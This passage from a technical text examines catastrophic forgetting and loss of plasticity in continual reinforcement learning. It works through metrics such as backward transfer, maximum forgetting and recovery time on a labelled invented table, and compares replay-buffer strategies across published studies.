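A policy can also lose a skill while its environment stays the same, because its own behaviour determines which states it visits. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that had learned part of a task before training on all of it. They call the states an agent meets early "close" and those it reaches only after handling the close ones "far". Training on the close states also changes the agent's behaviour in the far ones, because it uses the same weights in both.

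One of Wołczyk and colleagues' toy examples is nearly the same as the two-regime policy above. An agent walks along a line to fetch an apple and then walks home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and moves right with probability $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $o$ is the observation, and the bias $b$ applies on both trips. The overlap between the two phases is $(1-c^2)/(1+c^2)$, which approaches 1 as $c$ shrinks. Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the agent to walk home, then gave it the full task. It forgot more of how to walk home when $c$ was smaller, as expected from the greater overlap, and when the apple was farther away, which kept it in the outward phase for longer.

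The same pattern appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with a long series of rooms. An agent trained from Room 7 onwards then had to play from the beginning. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while it learned the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps it began to reach Room 7 again and improved there, but never regained its original level. Agents trained with either of two methods that protect old behaviour kept a stable success rate in that room.

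The initial gap can be small, as it was in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting network had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps and scored about 5,000 points, the best result for a neural network at the time. It copied the program imperfectly and rarely left the first level, so further training took place mostly there. During ordinary fine-tuning, the network lost existing skills and did not recover them. Adding a penalty for departing from the original policy, to prevent forgetting, raised the score above 10,000. This is strong evidence that forgetting, rather than a lack of knowledge, had held the agent back.

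Partial forgetting can ruin a task that takes many correct actions in a row. In a simulated robot task, the success rate at pushing an object round a wall fell to zero after 100,000 steps, although the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. When the robot relearned the task, it learned a different solution. Similarly, a proxy policy that keeps queues short stops encountering long ones, and may have lost the ability to clear a long queue by the time an outage creates one.

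Later papers disagree about how general the problem is. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts forgetting among the central failures of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in large pre-trained models that control robots from images and instructions, even when they learn one task after another. That result depended on combining a large model, reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and training only a small set of added weights. Without any one of these, the model quickly lost its earlier abilities, as did a network of 12 million parameters used in its place.

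Wołczyk and colleagues found forgetting at every network size they tried, but they did not test models above a billion parameters, so the two results are compatible. A controller for a proxy is probably much closer in size to the small network. A large model can still lose what it has learned. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to use tools and repeatedly found checkpoints that failed tasks an earlier checkpoint had solved. Some of that gap may be luck, since a single success at an earlier checkpoint counts as solving the task.

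### When the network can no longer learn

Slow recovery can also come from loss of plasticity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) defines this as when an agent that trains on one set of conditions and then another ends up worse on the second than an agent that trained only on the second.

They tested this with PPO, an on-policy method that limits the size of each policy change. Their agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes. Each round brought either a new scrambling of the input pixels, a new set of 100 mazes, or 100 more mazes added to the old ones. One agent kept its weights between rounds, and another started each round with new random weights. When the pixels were rescrambled or the mazes were replaced, the agent that kept its weights fell behind the one that restarted. The new mazes came from the same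 distribution as the old ones, so even relevant experience left the network in a worse state for learning. When mazes accumulated, keeping the weights improved performance on the training mazes but reduced it on unseen ones.

Large weights and "dead" units, which output zero for every input, were correlated with poor learning in these experiments, but the cause is still disputed. Tang and colleagues list several candidates, including inactive neurons, the gradual loss of useful properties of the initial weights, and badly tuned settings. Penalising weights for moving far from their initial values helped Juliani and Ash's agents under all three kinds of change. Resetting only the final layer did not help under any of them.

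An agent can have both forgetting and loss of plasticity, and an engineer needs two measurements to tell them apart. First, before any retraining, the engineer tests the agent on the old regime and compares its score with the one it had at the end of training on that regime. A drop means forgetting. Second, the engineer trains a copy of the old network and a freshly initialised one on a regime that neither has seen, with the same amount of data. The old network has nothing to forget on that regime, so if it learns less well than the new one, it may have lost plasticity.

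The second test has a weakness, because saturation can produce the same result. The two-action policy at a logit of −4 needs 76 units where a fresh one needs 13, even though all three of its weights work perfectly. A longer test helps because a saturated policy should eventually catch up, though this may take a long time. Another check is to reset only the final layer of a copy, which makes its action probabilities roughly even again. If the copy then learns as fast as the fresh network, saturation was probably the problem, but if it still lags, the problem is in the earlier layers.

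Changing the update rule can also show that a network that recovers slowly is still able to learn. Mei and Osband trained a network to label every handwritten digit as the same wrong digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then gave it 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with the correct answers. The final error rose steadily with the length of the wrong training under ordinary policy gradient, but stayed flat under their modified gradient. The wrong training was the same in both cases, so the ordinary update caused the higher error.

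## Measuring forgetting, recovery and the cost to reliability

To measure how much a policy forgets, an engineer has to reintroduce old regimes and watch what the policy does. A simulator makes this easy. A regime may take months to return in service, so most measurement has to happen before deployment or on a copy of the live policy.

### A test in which regimes return

The engineer first lists the regimes, including the rare ones, and chooses a fixed set of test conditions for each. For the proxy, the regimes might be night, midday and a sale, when traffic surges. The policy then trains in each regime in turn, for about as long as that regime lasts in service, and the engineer records its score at the end of each training period.

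The engineer also keeps testing the policy on inactive regimes, because forgetting can start late. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car, first in perpendicular spaces and then in spaces at three other angles. An off-policy agent could still park in perpendicular spaces at the end of the second task but began to lose that skill about halfway through the third, so a single test after the second task would have shown no forgetting.

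Each probe needs enough episodes to detect the loss that matters. Nolle and colleagues ran 30 episodes per test in their single-task baselines. With 30 episodes, a fall in success from 90% to 80% is only about one standard error of the difference, so chance could easily produce it. With 300 episodes, the same fall is more than three standard errors.

After the first pass, each regime returns, and the engineer measures how long the policy takes to reach a threshold chosen in advance. The engineer compares this with the time taken by a fresh policy with the same settings, trained only in that regime. *SPIRE* (2026) trains controllers in a sequence of situations and uses the same threshold to time how long experienced and fresh controllers take to learn a new task. When the first situation returns, it scores the start and end of the visit separately. A low score at the start and a normal one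 at the end suggest that the policy forgot and then recovered. If both scores are low, the policy did not recover by the end of the visit.

Momentum left in the optimiser from earlier training can affect how quickly a policy recovers. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) reset the optimiser before each short retraining test so that the result would reflect only the saved policy. A test meant to predict recovery in service should instead keep whatever state the live system would carry over.

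### The measures, worked through on one table

The scores below are invented. Each is the share of requests that the proxy answers in time when tested in that regime. Each visit to a regime lasts 1,000 epochs, with extra tests during the two visits to the night regime.

| Epoch | Regime just trained | Night | Midday | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 250 | night | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
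| 500 | night | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 750 | night | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | night | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | midday | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | sale | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3,250 | night | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3,500 | night | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3,750 | night | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | night | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | midday | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 6,000 | sale | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

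Let $S_{i,j}$ be the score on regime $j$ after training in regime $i$, with the $T$ regimes numbered in the order of their first visits. After the first pass, backward transfer is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(S_{T,j} - S_{j,j}\bigr).$$

By epoch 3,000, night has fallen from 0.90 to 0.30 and midday from 0.80 to 0.60, so backward transfer is −0.40. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps in a regime that the policy has not yet trained in. With $b_j$ as the untrained score,

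$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\bigl(S_{j-1,j} - b_j\bigr).$$

Just before its first visit to each condition, the policy scores 0.20 on midday and 0.50 on the sale. An untrained policy scores 0.10 on each, so forward transfer, the average gain, is 0.25. Both measures come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which also notes that testing more than once per task turns each column of such a table into a learning curve.

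The order of the indices is easy to get wrong. Nolle and colleagues print the standard formulas, but their text reverses the indices, describing the first as the task under test and the second as the task just learned. The slip is probably only in the wording, but code written from that description would give a backward transfer of −0.55 for the table above, because it would subtract the night and midday scores from the sale scores.

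"Forward transfer" also has several meanings. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares a model's score on each task, just after training on it, with that of a separate model trained only on that task. If fresh policies reached 0.95 in both midday and the sale, this version would give −0.10, whereas the first gave +0.25. Earlier training gave the policy a head start but left it slightly worse than a fresh policy by the end of training.

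A third version uses the whole learning curve. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) computes $(A - A_{\text{fresh}})/(1 - A_{\text{fresh}})$, where $A$ is the policy's average success rate during training and $A_{\text{fresh}}$ is the average for a policy trained from scratch. The same formula works for a returning regime. Joining the test scores with straight lines gives an average of 0.60 for the first night period, when the policy was fresh, and 0.725 for the second. The formula then gives 0.31, so the policy had kept something useful.

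Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, a paper on training from stored experience, report forgetting with the opposite sign and divide by $T$ instead of $T-1$. Their formula turns the backward transfer of −0.40 into a forgetting score of 0.27. They also add two measures for tasks that return. Maximum forgetting compares the end of a regime's first visit with the last test before its second:

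$$\text{Max-F}_j = S_j(\text{end of first visit}) - S_j(\text{just before second visit}).$$

Maximum forgetting is 0.60 for night, 0.50 for midday and 0.30 for the sale. Backward transfer showed a loss of only 0.20 for midday because only the sale had followed it. Maximum forgetting treats the regimes more equally because it measures each one after every other regime has followed it once.

Maximum forgetting can miss a policy's lowest score. The sale score dropped to 0.30 at epoch 4,000, and midday training then raised it to 0.60. If a sale had begun at epoch 4,000, the policy would have scored 0.60 below its earlier level. When regimes return at unpredictable times, the lowest score since training on a regime ended is a safer measure. Alyahya and colleagues also report an average of these minimums.

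Alyahya and colleagues measure recovery as the score at the end of the second visit divided by the score at the end of the first. The ratio is 1.00 for night, 1.10 for midday and 1.00 for the sale. They acknowledge that a value above 1 may only mean that the first visit was too short. The ratio also needs a scale on which an untrained policy scores about zero, so they rescale their scores. With the raw returns of the three-by-three grid, an agent whose return fell from −3 to −5 would have a "recovery" of 1.67.

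Because this ratio leaves out time, the engineer also needs the recovery time $R$, the time from a regime's return until the score reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the night score reaches it by the test at 500 epochs, and the fresh policy's score reaches it by the test at 750. The tests are 250 epochs apart, so they locate each crossing only to within 250 epochs. Noisy scores should be smoothed with a moving average, since a single unusually high score could otherwise end the recovery period too early.

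The total reward lost during recovery is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{R}\bigl(S_{\text{ref}} - S_t\bigr),$$

where $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier level and $S_t$ the score $t$ epochs after the return. For night, again with straight lines between tests, $C$ is about 160. If the proxy handles 1,000 requests per epoch, that is 160,000 more late answers than usual. A fresh policy would have lost about 290 before reaching the threshold.

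### When the measures disagree

A policy can lose nearly all of its score in an old regime and still relearn that regime quickly. Ashley's master's thesis, *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks* (University of Alberta, 2020), measured both effects in a small network that classified handwritten digits. The network first learned to tell ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then returned to each pair. Each phase ended once the network's running accuracy stayed above 90% for five steps.

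Ashley compared four optimisers, which are rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent follows the current gradient. Momentum adds a running average of past gradients, RMSProp adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines the two. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

| Optimiser | Accuracy on first task after learning the second | Steps to learn first task | Steps to relearn it | Average speed-up |
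|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 8% | 106 | 52 | 3.4 |
| Momentum | 2% | 136 | 155 | 1.2 |
| RMSProp | 26% | 60 | 49 | 1.8 |
| Adam | 2% | 83 | 136 | 0.67 |

RMSProp retained the most, but plain gradient descent had the largest speed-up in relearning. Adam and momentum would look similar to an engineer who measured only retention, since both retained about equally little, but with Adam, relearning the task took longer than learning it the first time.

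In the momentum row, the average speed-up is above 1 even though relearning took longer on average. This can happen because Ashley's speed-up is an average of ratios, one for each run, so a few very fast recoveries can raise it a lot. For example, if two runs each take 100 steps to learn a task, then relearn it in 25 and 300 steps, their speed-ups are 4 and 0.33. These average 2.2, although relearning took longer in total. The times are therefore worth reporting as well as the ratio.

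The first return may not be typical either. When Ashley repeated the sequence with plain gradient descent, the network took 117, 49, 27 and 21 steps on its four visits to the first task. A test with only one return would have overstated the later recovery times. The task was classifying labelled digits, where the network gets the correct answer at every step, so a policy that has to discover good actions by trial and error may not improve this way.

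Measuring retention or relearning requires a clear boundary between tasks. For settings without one, Ashley used pairwise interference, the change in error on one example after an update on another. At the proxy, an engineer could take one training step on night data and check how much it changes the policy's midday behaviour. This directly tests the gradient overlap that determined forgetting in the three-weight policy. It gives an early warning, but a single step can't show how the policy will change over thousands of steps.

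In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) conclude that replacing one sound measure of forgetting with another can dramatically change a study's findings. When measuring forgetting across separate supervised tasks, they recommend reporting both retention and relearning. Within a reinforcement-learning task, they recommend reporting at least pairwise interference.

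### From recovery time to reliability

Whether a recovery time is acceptable depends on how long the regime lasts. If recovery takes $R$ and the visit lasts $L$, the policy performs below standard for a share

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R}{L}\right)$$

of the visit. In the grid run that Hamadanian and colleagues report, recovery took about 2,000 epochs. This spoils half of a 4,000-epoch visit and a sixth of a 12,000-epoch one. In the invented table, night recovers in 500 epochs out of 1,000, so half of that visit is substandard too.

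Dividing the lost reward $C$ by $L$ accounts for how bad the substandard part is, which the share does not measure. For night it gives $160/1{,}000$, an average loss of 16 percentage points of success over the visit. The policy loses another 1.5 points between reaching the threshold and returning to its old level.

Rare regimes tend to do worst on this measure. Their visits are often short, which makes $L$ small, and their long absences make $R$ larger. When $R$ exceeds $L$, the visit ends before the policy has recovered.

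An overall average can conceal this almost completely. Suppose that a policy succeeds 99% of the time in every regime, and that forgetting then cuts its success to 40% in a regime that is active 1% of the time. The overall success rate becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.984.$$

The rare regime now produces 38% of all failures, although overall success has only dropped from 99% to 98.4%. These failures are also clustered in time. If the regime occupies 1% of the year in a single stretch, most requests fail for more than three and a half days in a row. The engineer should therefore report success separately for each regime, with the worst one next to the average.

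The score should also measure what users depend on. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) measures forgetting in one group of tasks by success rate instead of reward, because a higher reward there does not always mean the agent completes the task more often. It compares performance over 20 episodes when a task restarts with performance when the agent last saw that task. An operator can make this comparison with live data and no probes. If the policy is learning during those 20 episodes, the average includes some of the recovery and understates the loss.

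### Results that look safer than they are

A low forgetting score can mean that the policy never learned much. One baseline that Alyahya and colleagues tested on Atari games had a low forgetting score because it played little better than at random and so had almost no performance to lose. The score at the end of each first visit therefore has to appear beside any measure of forgetting.

Testing with few random seeds can also make a method look more reliable than it is. If one seed in five leads to a policy that fails to recover, a test with five seeds has a 33% chance of missing the problem entirely. With 20 seeds, the chance is about 1%. Nolle and colleagues ran three to five seeds per method, and Alyahya and colleagues ran five. Such small numbers are common because the runs are expensive. Alyahya and colleagues found that the differences between three versions of their method were mostly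 no larger than the differences between seeds. So few seeds can reveal a large effect, but they can't rule out occasional failures to recover.

Measures of recovery time should account for runs that never recover. Suppose that six runs out of ten recover in 500 epochs and the other four have not recovered when the test ends at 3,000. Averaging only the six gives 500 and leaves out the four worst results. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves, a method from survival analysis, for the similar problem of timing how robots recover from a physical disturbance. The curve estimates the share of runs that have not yet recovered at each time, and it includes unfinished runs for as long as the test followed them. A policy that breaks down completely should stay in the count as unrecovered.

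Testing a policy only on the active regime hides forgetting until the old regime returns, as happened in the grid run. The probes that reveal the loss earlier can also serve as release tests for a policy that keeps learning after deployment.

Regimes that resemble each other need probes too. The parking tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces, yet the on-policy agent's success at perpendicular parking collapsed as soon as it began training on spaces at 25 degrees. Nolle and colleagues had expected an agent to learn the tasks one after another without forgetting. Over all four tasks, the on-policy agent's backward transfer was −0.904 on a scale where −1 is total loss. Regimes can be similar in how they look to the policy or in the actions they need. The three-weight policy forgot most when the inputs looked alike but the correct actions differed.

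Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a University College London study posted online in 2026, tested whether the similarity between an original and an altered task affects forgetting. An agent learned the way across a network of nodes, trained on an altered network for another 2,500 episodes, and then returned to the original. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three network sizes and found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity on forgetting. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was about twice as high for the most similar networks as for slightly less similar ones, but this is weak evidence because few of the generated networks were that similar.

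The study used tabular Q-learning, and the two networks shared rows in the table, so training on the second could overwrite entries for the first. This could not happen in the grid, where each mode had its own rows. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps to the goal, so an agent that improved on the first network counted as having forgotten. Because the agent chose its actions partly at random during the tests, this measure would usually have shown some forgetting even if the table had not changed. For neural networks, Graham cites two supervised-learning studies that found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. None of these results would justify skipping the probe for a regime that looks familiar.

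## Training on stored experience from earlier regimes

A single policy can learn several regimes when they alternate quickly. A replay buffer creates a similar mix of training experience for an agent that encounters one regime at a time. For example, an update made at midday still uses some data from the night.

### How old samples hold a behaviour in place

The three-weight policy shows how much old data an update needs. Suppose that a share $m$ of each midday update comes from stored night data, and that these data give a correct gradient. With $\rho$ as the overlap between the regimes, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the probabilities of the correct action at night and midday, the night behaviour improves whenever

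$$m\,p_A(1-p_A) > \rho\,(1-m)\,p_B(1-p_B).$$

Stored night data have little effect while the policy is nearly certain at night, because $p_A(1-p_A)$ is then close to zero. As the policy becomes less certain, that term grows and the stored data correct it more strongly. The share $m$ of night data in each update determines how far the night probability falls before the decline stops. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and the policy has reached a probability of 0.9 at midday. If half of each update is night data, the decline stops at a night probability of 0.92. With a quarter, it stops at 0.68. With a tenth, the night data cannot stop the decline at that point, and the night behaviour keeps getting worse until the midday probability reaches about 0.96.

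A plain policy-gradient method computes an incorrect gradient from stored data. Suppose hedging earns 1 and waiting earns 0.5, the current policy chooses each half the time, and the method subtracts no value prediction. On fresh data, the gradient for the log-odds of hedging averages +0.125. If the stored data come from a policy that waited nine times in ten, the same formula gives −0.175. Training would then favour waiting, the worse action, because it appears so often in the stored data.

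The standard correction multiplies each sample by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. In this example, ratios of 5 for hedging and 0.56 for waiting restore the average of +0.125. A good value prediction would also correct the update's direction here. But in a longer task, the stored return also depends on what the old policy did next, so the full correction multiplies together one ratio for each later decision. Fifty ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 9,100 and fifty of 0.8 to about 0.00001, so a few samples dominate the update.

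Some policy-gradient methods still reuse old data. CLEAR, published by Rolnick and colleagues in 2019, combines a correction of this kind with training the policy to imitate its own stored behaviour. Alyahya and colleagues point out that CLEAR stored between 5 million and 450 million frames in its published tests and did worse at the smallest size. Methods that learn action values avoid the long product of ratios, because the Q-learning target does not depend on which policy chose the action.

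### Four parking angles and one buffer

Nolle and colleagues compared three algorithms on their parking tasks. PPO is on-policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy and learns both action values and a policy from a replay buffer. Drama learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO policy on experience that the model simulates. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps on perpendicular spaces, then on spaces at 25 degrees, at 50 degrees, and parallel to the road. Nolle and colleagues chose the reward and all settings using only the perpendicular task, as if they didn't know the later tasks.

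PPO and Drama lost most of their success at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch, but SAC kept its success until about step 1.25 million. SAC's buffer held a million samples and discarded the oldest first, so at step 1 million it contained equal numbers from the first two angles. By step 1.25 million only a quarter of the samples showed perpendicular parking, and by step 1.5 million none did. SAC therefore began to forget before the old data had run out.

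The pattern held when the tasks came in reverse order: SAC kept each skill while enough of its samples remained. However, all three agents did worse at the diagonal and perpendicular tasks after starting with parallel parking than when trained on those tasks alone. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the early training left a bias that hindered later learning despite replay.

In another run, Nolle and colleagues picked one of the four tasks at random for each episode. Each task still got about 500,000 of the 2 million steps. All three agents reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on one task, which shows that their networks could hold all four behaviours and that the order of the data had caused the loss.

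A buffer can preserve only what the agent has learned. PPO levelled off at about 60% success in parallel parking after a million steps of training on that task alone. The reward function scored a car facing backwards in the space as far from its goal, although either direction should have counted. Parallel parking worked only after a change to the reward and a new search for settings.

The comparison is good evidence that old samples delay forgetting, but PPO and SAC differ in more than their use of a buffer, and Nolle and colleagues did not vary the buffer's size. Drama's failure also shows that a learned model is not enough to prevent forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that Drama's model may have applied to every angle while the policy trained inside it still specialised in the current angle.

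### Which samples to keep

Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) tested four buffers on three workload schedules, using the simulated proxy and double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning that is less prone to overestimating action values. In the first schedule, three workloads took turns. In the second, two workloads alternated for a long time before a third appeared. In the last, one of three workloads disappeared for a long time and then returned.

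| Buffer | How it supplies training data | Schedule that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Only recent samples | Three workloads taking turns |
| Large | Nearly everything ever seen | A new workload after a long history |
| Long- and short-term | Equal draws from a large and a small buffer | A workload that returns after a long absence |
| One per workload | Equal draws from each workload's buffer | None outright, but worse than the combined buffer when a new workload appears |

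Even the small buffer held a million samples. Each visit to a workload in the rotating schedule lasted about 730,000 samples, as long as a policy needs to learn one workload. At the end of a visit, the buffer therefore held about 270,000 samples from the previous workload and none from the one before that.

The large buffer has the opposite weakness. If two workloads have filled it over 20 visits, a new workload makes up less than 5% of the samples after its first visit, so the agent learns it slowly. Adding a small buffer of recent data solves this. But if a workload has been absent so long that it makes up 5% of the large buffer and none of the small one, it supplies only 2.5% of the training data.

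Separate buffers guarantee each workload a share, but the agent must then know which workload each sample belongs to. Hamadanian and colleagues concluded that none of the four was reliable on every schedule, and that training a separate on-policy agent for each workload was more robust.

They also found that the sizes of the rewards matter. Typical delays were around 10 milliseconds in one workload and 500 in another. A 10% prediction error is 1 millisecond in the first and 50 in the second, and squaring the errors makes the second count 2,500 times as much. Without rescaling, DQN's performance suffered on the workloads with small delays. Sampling equally from each regime therefore does not guarantee that the regimes have equal influence on training.

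Uniform sampling can also favour early experience. If a store keeps everything and the agent draws from it at a constant rate throughout training, about 33% of all draws come from the first tenth of the agent's experience and 0.5% from the last tenth, because earlier samples are available for more draws. Hamadanian and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor results of MBPO, a method that generates simulated experience from stored samples and collects it in a second buffer, to a skew of this kind. Replacing MBPO's learned model with the true environment made almost no difference to its results.

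### Two studies in which tasks return

Alyahya and colleagues propose ARROW, which divides a fixed amount of storage between recent and old experience without using task labels. It builds on DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. One buffer holds the latest 262,144 observations. The other holds the same number, as 512 chunks of 512 steps, chosen by reservoir sampling. Each chunk gets a random number when it arrives, and the buffer keeps the 512 chunks with the highest numbers, so every chunk seen so far has an equal chance of being in it. The agent draws from the two buffers with equal probability. The DreamerV3 baseline had the same total capacity but kept only recent data.

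Alyahya and colleagues ran five seeds on six dissimilar Atari games and on six variants of CoinRun, a platform game. Agents trained on each task in either one long visit or two visits half as long. The table gives median scores, scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an ARROW agent trained only on that task. For the two-visit runs, the forgetting column gives maximum forgetting.

| Tasks | Visits | Forgetting, ARROW | Forgetting, DreamerV3 | Final average, ARROW | Final average, DreamerV3 |
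|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 1 | 0.12 | 2.26 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Atari | 2 | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| CoinRun | 1 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| CoinRun | 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

The choice of samples made a large difference to forgetting on Atari. The gap when each game was visited once is partly due to DreamerV3's unusually high scores in Frostbite, which had further to fall. When the games came in reverse order, forgetting was 0.26 for ARROW and 0.89 for DreamerV3. ARROW was slower to learn new Atari games because half of its training data came from the long-term buffer. Its forward transfer was −0.19, compared with 0.61 for DreamerV3. In the single pass through CoinRun, DreamerV3 forgot more but finished with the higher average.

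Giving the long-term buffer a larger share of the storage budget reduced forgetting but also reduced forward transfer. When that share was a quarter, half and three-quarters, forgetting in the single pass through Atari was 0.34, 0.12 and 0.02, and forward transfer was −0.09, −0.19 and −0.47. An equal split is a reasonable starting point, but given the variation between seeds, it has not been shown to be the best.

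Reservoir sampling does not protect a rare regime indefinitely. After six tasks of equal length, each has about 85 of the 512 stored chunks. If 54 more tasks follow and the first never returns, about nine of its chunks remain.

A larger buffer doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) trained DQN agents on sequences of five tasks, going through each sequence four times. The tasks were versions of Flappy Bird with progressively narrower gaps, a game of catching progressively faster fruit, and dungeon rooms that added darkness, monsters and traps. Each visit to a task lasted 300,000 steps, and each method was run with ten seeds. Most agents had a buffer of 50,000 samples, a sixth of one visit, while an agent called "Perfect Memory" had a buffer of 1.5 million, enough for a full cycle through the five tasks.

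Once full, the larger buffer always held equal numbers of samples from all five tasks. It prevented most forgetting in the fruit game, but the agent began to forget in Flappy Bird by the second or third cycle and in the dungeon by the fourth. This later forgetting might not have appeared in a test with only one or two cycles.

Ordinary DQN had an average return of 0.60 over the five dungeon tasks and the whole run, compared with 0.67 with the full-cycle buffer and 0.77 for double DQN with the small buffer. Correcting overestimated values helped more than storing 30 times as much data, which suggests that some of the loss came from unstable value estimates rather than missing samples.

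An agent could also forget a task while training on it. In the dungeon, ordinary DQN lost performance on the first task when it began its second round of training on that task. Poole and colleagues call this self-forgetting. They say the likely cause is that the buffer still held samples from the fifth task, so the agent kept training on the wrong data after the switch. The buffer holds 50,000 samples, so the old ones take 50,000 steps to clear. They tested the agents only every 60,000 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the drop began while the old samples were still there. At the proxy, an operator might see response times get worse after the daytime regime returns, even though the policy was adequate when the regime switched.

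Their own method also stores the network's values for old state-action pairs, and penalises the network when its current estimates differ from the stored ones. The simple version saves values only at the end of a task. If the agent has learned the task badly, the penalty preserves bad estimates, and some runs in the dungeon failed completely. The improved version adds samples throughout training, refreshes the values for the current task, and applies the penalty from the start.

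These changes raised the average return in the dungeon from 0.64 to 0.91. Adding samples throughout training without the other two changes lowered the return to 0.24, although the paper's text describes that version as an improvement. Refreshing the values requires a task label for each sample. The tasks in each sequence were variations on one game, so the results don't show how well the method works on entirely different tasks.

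### Why studies disagree about on-policy learning

Nolle and colleagues conclude that off-policy algorithms are probably the better choice for changing environments. Experiments by Hamadanian and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this. They trained agents online in five simulated control tasks, each under four wind patterns. A2C, which is on-policy, had a higher average return than SAC, which is off-policy, in 18 of the 20 combinations, although the confidence ranges often overlapped.

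Hamadanian and colleagues also trained "oracle" agents offline on all the wind patterns in parallel, so that forgetting could not occur. A2C still beat SAC in 15 of the 20 combinations, so SAC was usually the weaker learner on these tasks even without forgetting. In the first wind pattern for a hopping robot, A2C scored 240 offline and 199 online, a drop of 17%. SAC dropped only 7%, from 184 to 172, but still scored lower than A2C. This drop from offline to online training also includes effects such as poor exploration, so it is only a rough measure of forgetting.

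Other tasks gave different results. In the pendulum task, SAC did better than A2C offline and worse online under every wind pattern. In a reaching task, double DQN, which is also off-policy, beat A2C by a wide margin. At the proxy, the two had almost the same average tail latency on one workload, 1,701 for double DQN and 1,716 for A2C. But the confidence range was ±47 for double DQN and ±710 for A2C, so an operator who cares about reliability would prefer double DQN there.

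*On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a short AAAI 2025 paper by Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues, reports forgetting and final performance separately. They trained PPO and SAC on five robot-arm tasks in sequence, with a million steps per task and 20 seeds. With no protection against forgetting, SAC had a forgetting score of 0.764 and PPO had 0.271. Yet SAC finished with a higher average success rate across the five tasks, at 0.212 compared with 0.164 for PPO.

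The forgetting score measures the drop from the end of each task's own training, so adding it to final performance recovers how well each agent learned the tasks in the first place:

$$\text{SAC: } 0.212 + 0.764 = 0.976, \qquad \text{PPO: } 0.164 + 0.271 = 0.435.$$

SAC learned almost every task and then lost 78% of that success. PPO learned fewer than half of them and lost 62%. With any of three methods that protect old behaviour, SAC finished between 0.64 and 0.84 and PPO between 0.35 and 0.39. SAC's main problem was forgetting, while PPO's was not learning the tasks well in the first place.

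SAC forgot severely in the study by Dziarmaga and colleagues but at first did not forget at all in the parking task, and the contents of the replay buffer probably explain the difference. Dziarmaga and colleagues used a setup similar to the one in *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), which empties SAC's replay buffer when a new task begins. If they kept that setting, their SAC agent had no old data to train on. Even when agents in *Continual World* trained on a task and then started the same task again, they sometimes gained little from their earlier training, and the emptied buffer was the biggest cause.

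An off-policy method can retain old behaviour only while its buffer contains suitable data, and it must also learn the task well. An engineer can check these two requirements separately by training each candidate algorithm on mixed data from all regimes before testing it on one regime at a time.

### Choosing the size and contents of a buffer

A buffer that discards the oldest data first must span more time than the longest absence of any regime. At two decisions a second, a proxy generates about 173,000 samples a day, so a buffer of a million samples covers just under six days. That is long enough to retain data from both day and night, but not from one annual sale to the next.

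With ten servers, the proxy's state is about 34 numbers, so a year of samples takes up about 9 gigabytes. If each observation were a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the same year would take about 775 gigabytes. Storage may therefore limit a robot with a camera, but probably not a proxy.

Even with the whole year stored, a one-day sale makes up only 1/365 of the samples. About half of training batches of 256 would contain no sale data. The engineer should therefore set each regime's share of a batch separately from the amount of data stored. With equal draws from night, midday and sale data, each batch would contain about 85 sale samples. If the regimes have no clear boundaries, the engineer can divide the samples into bands by traffic level and draw from every band.

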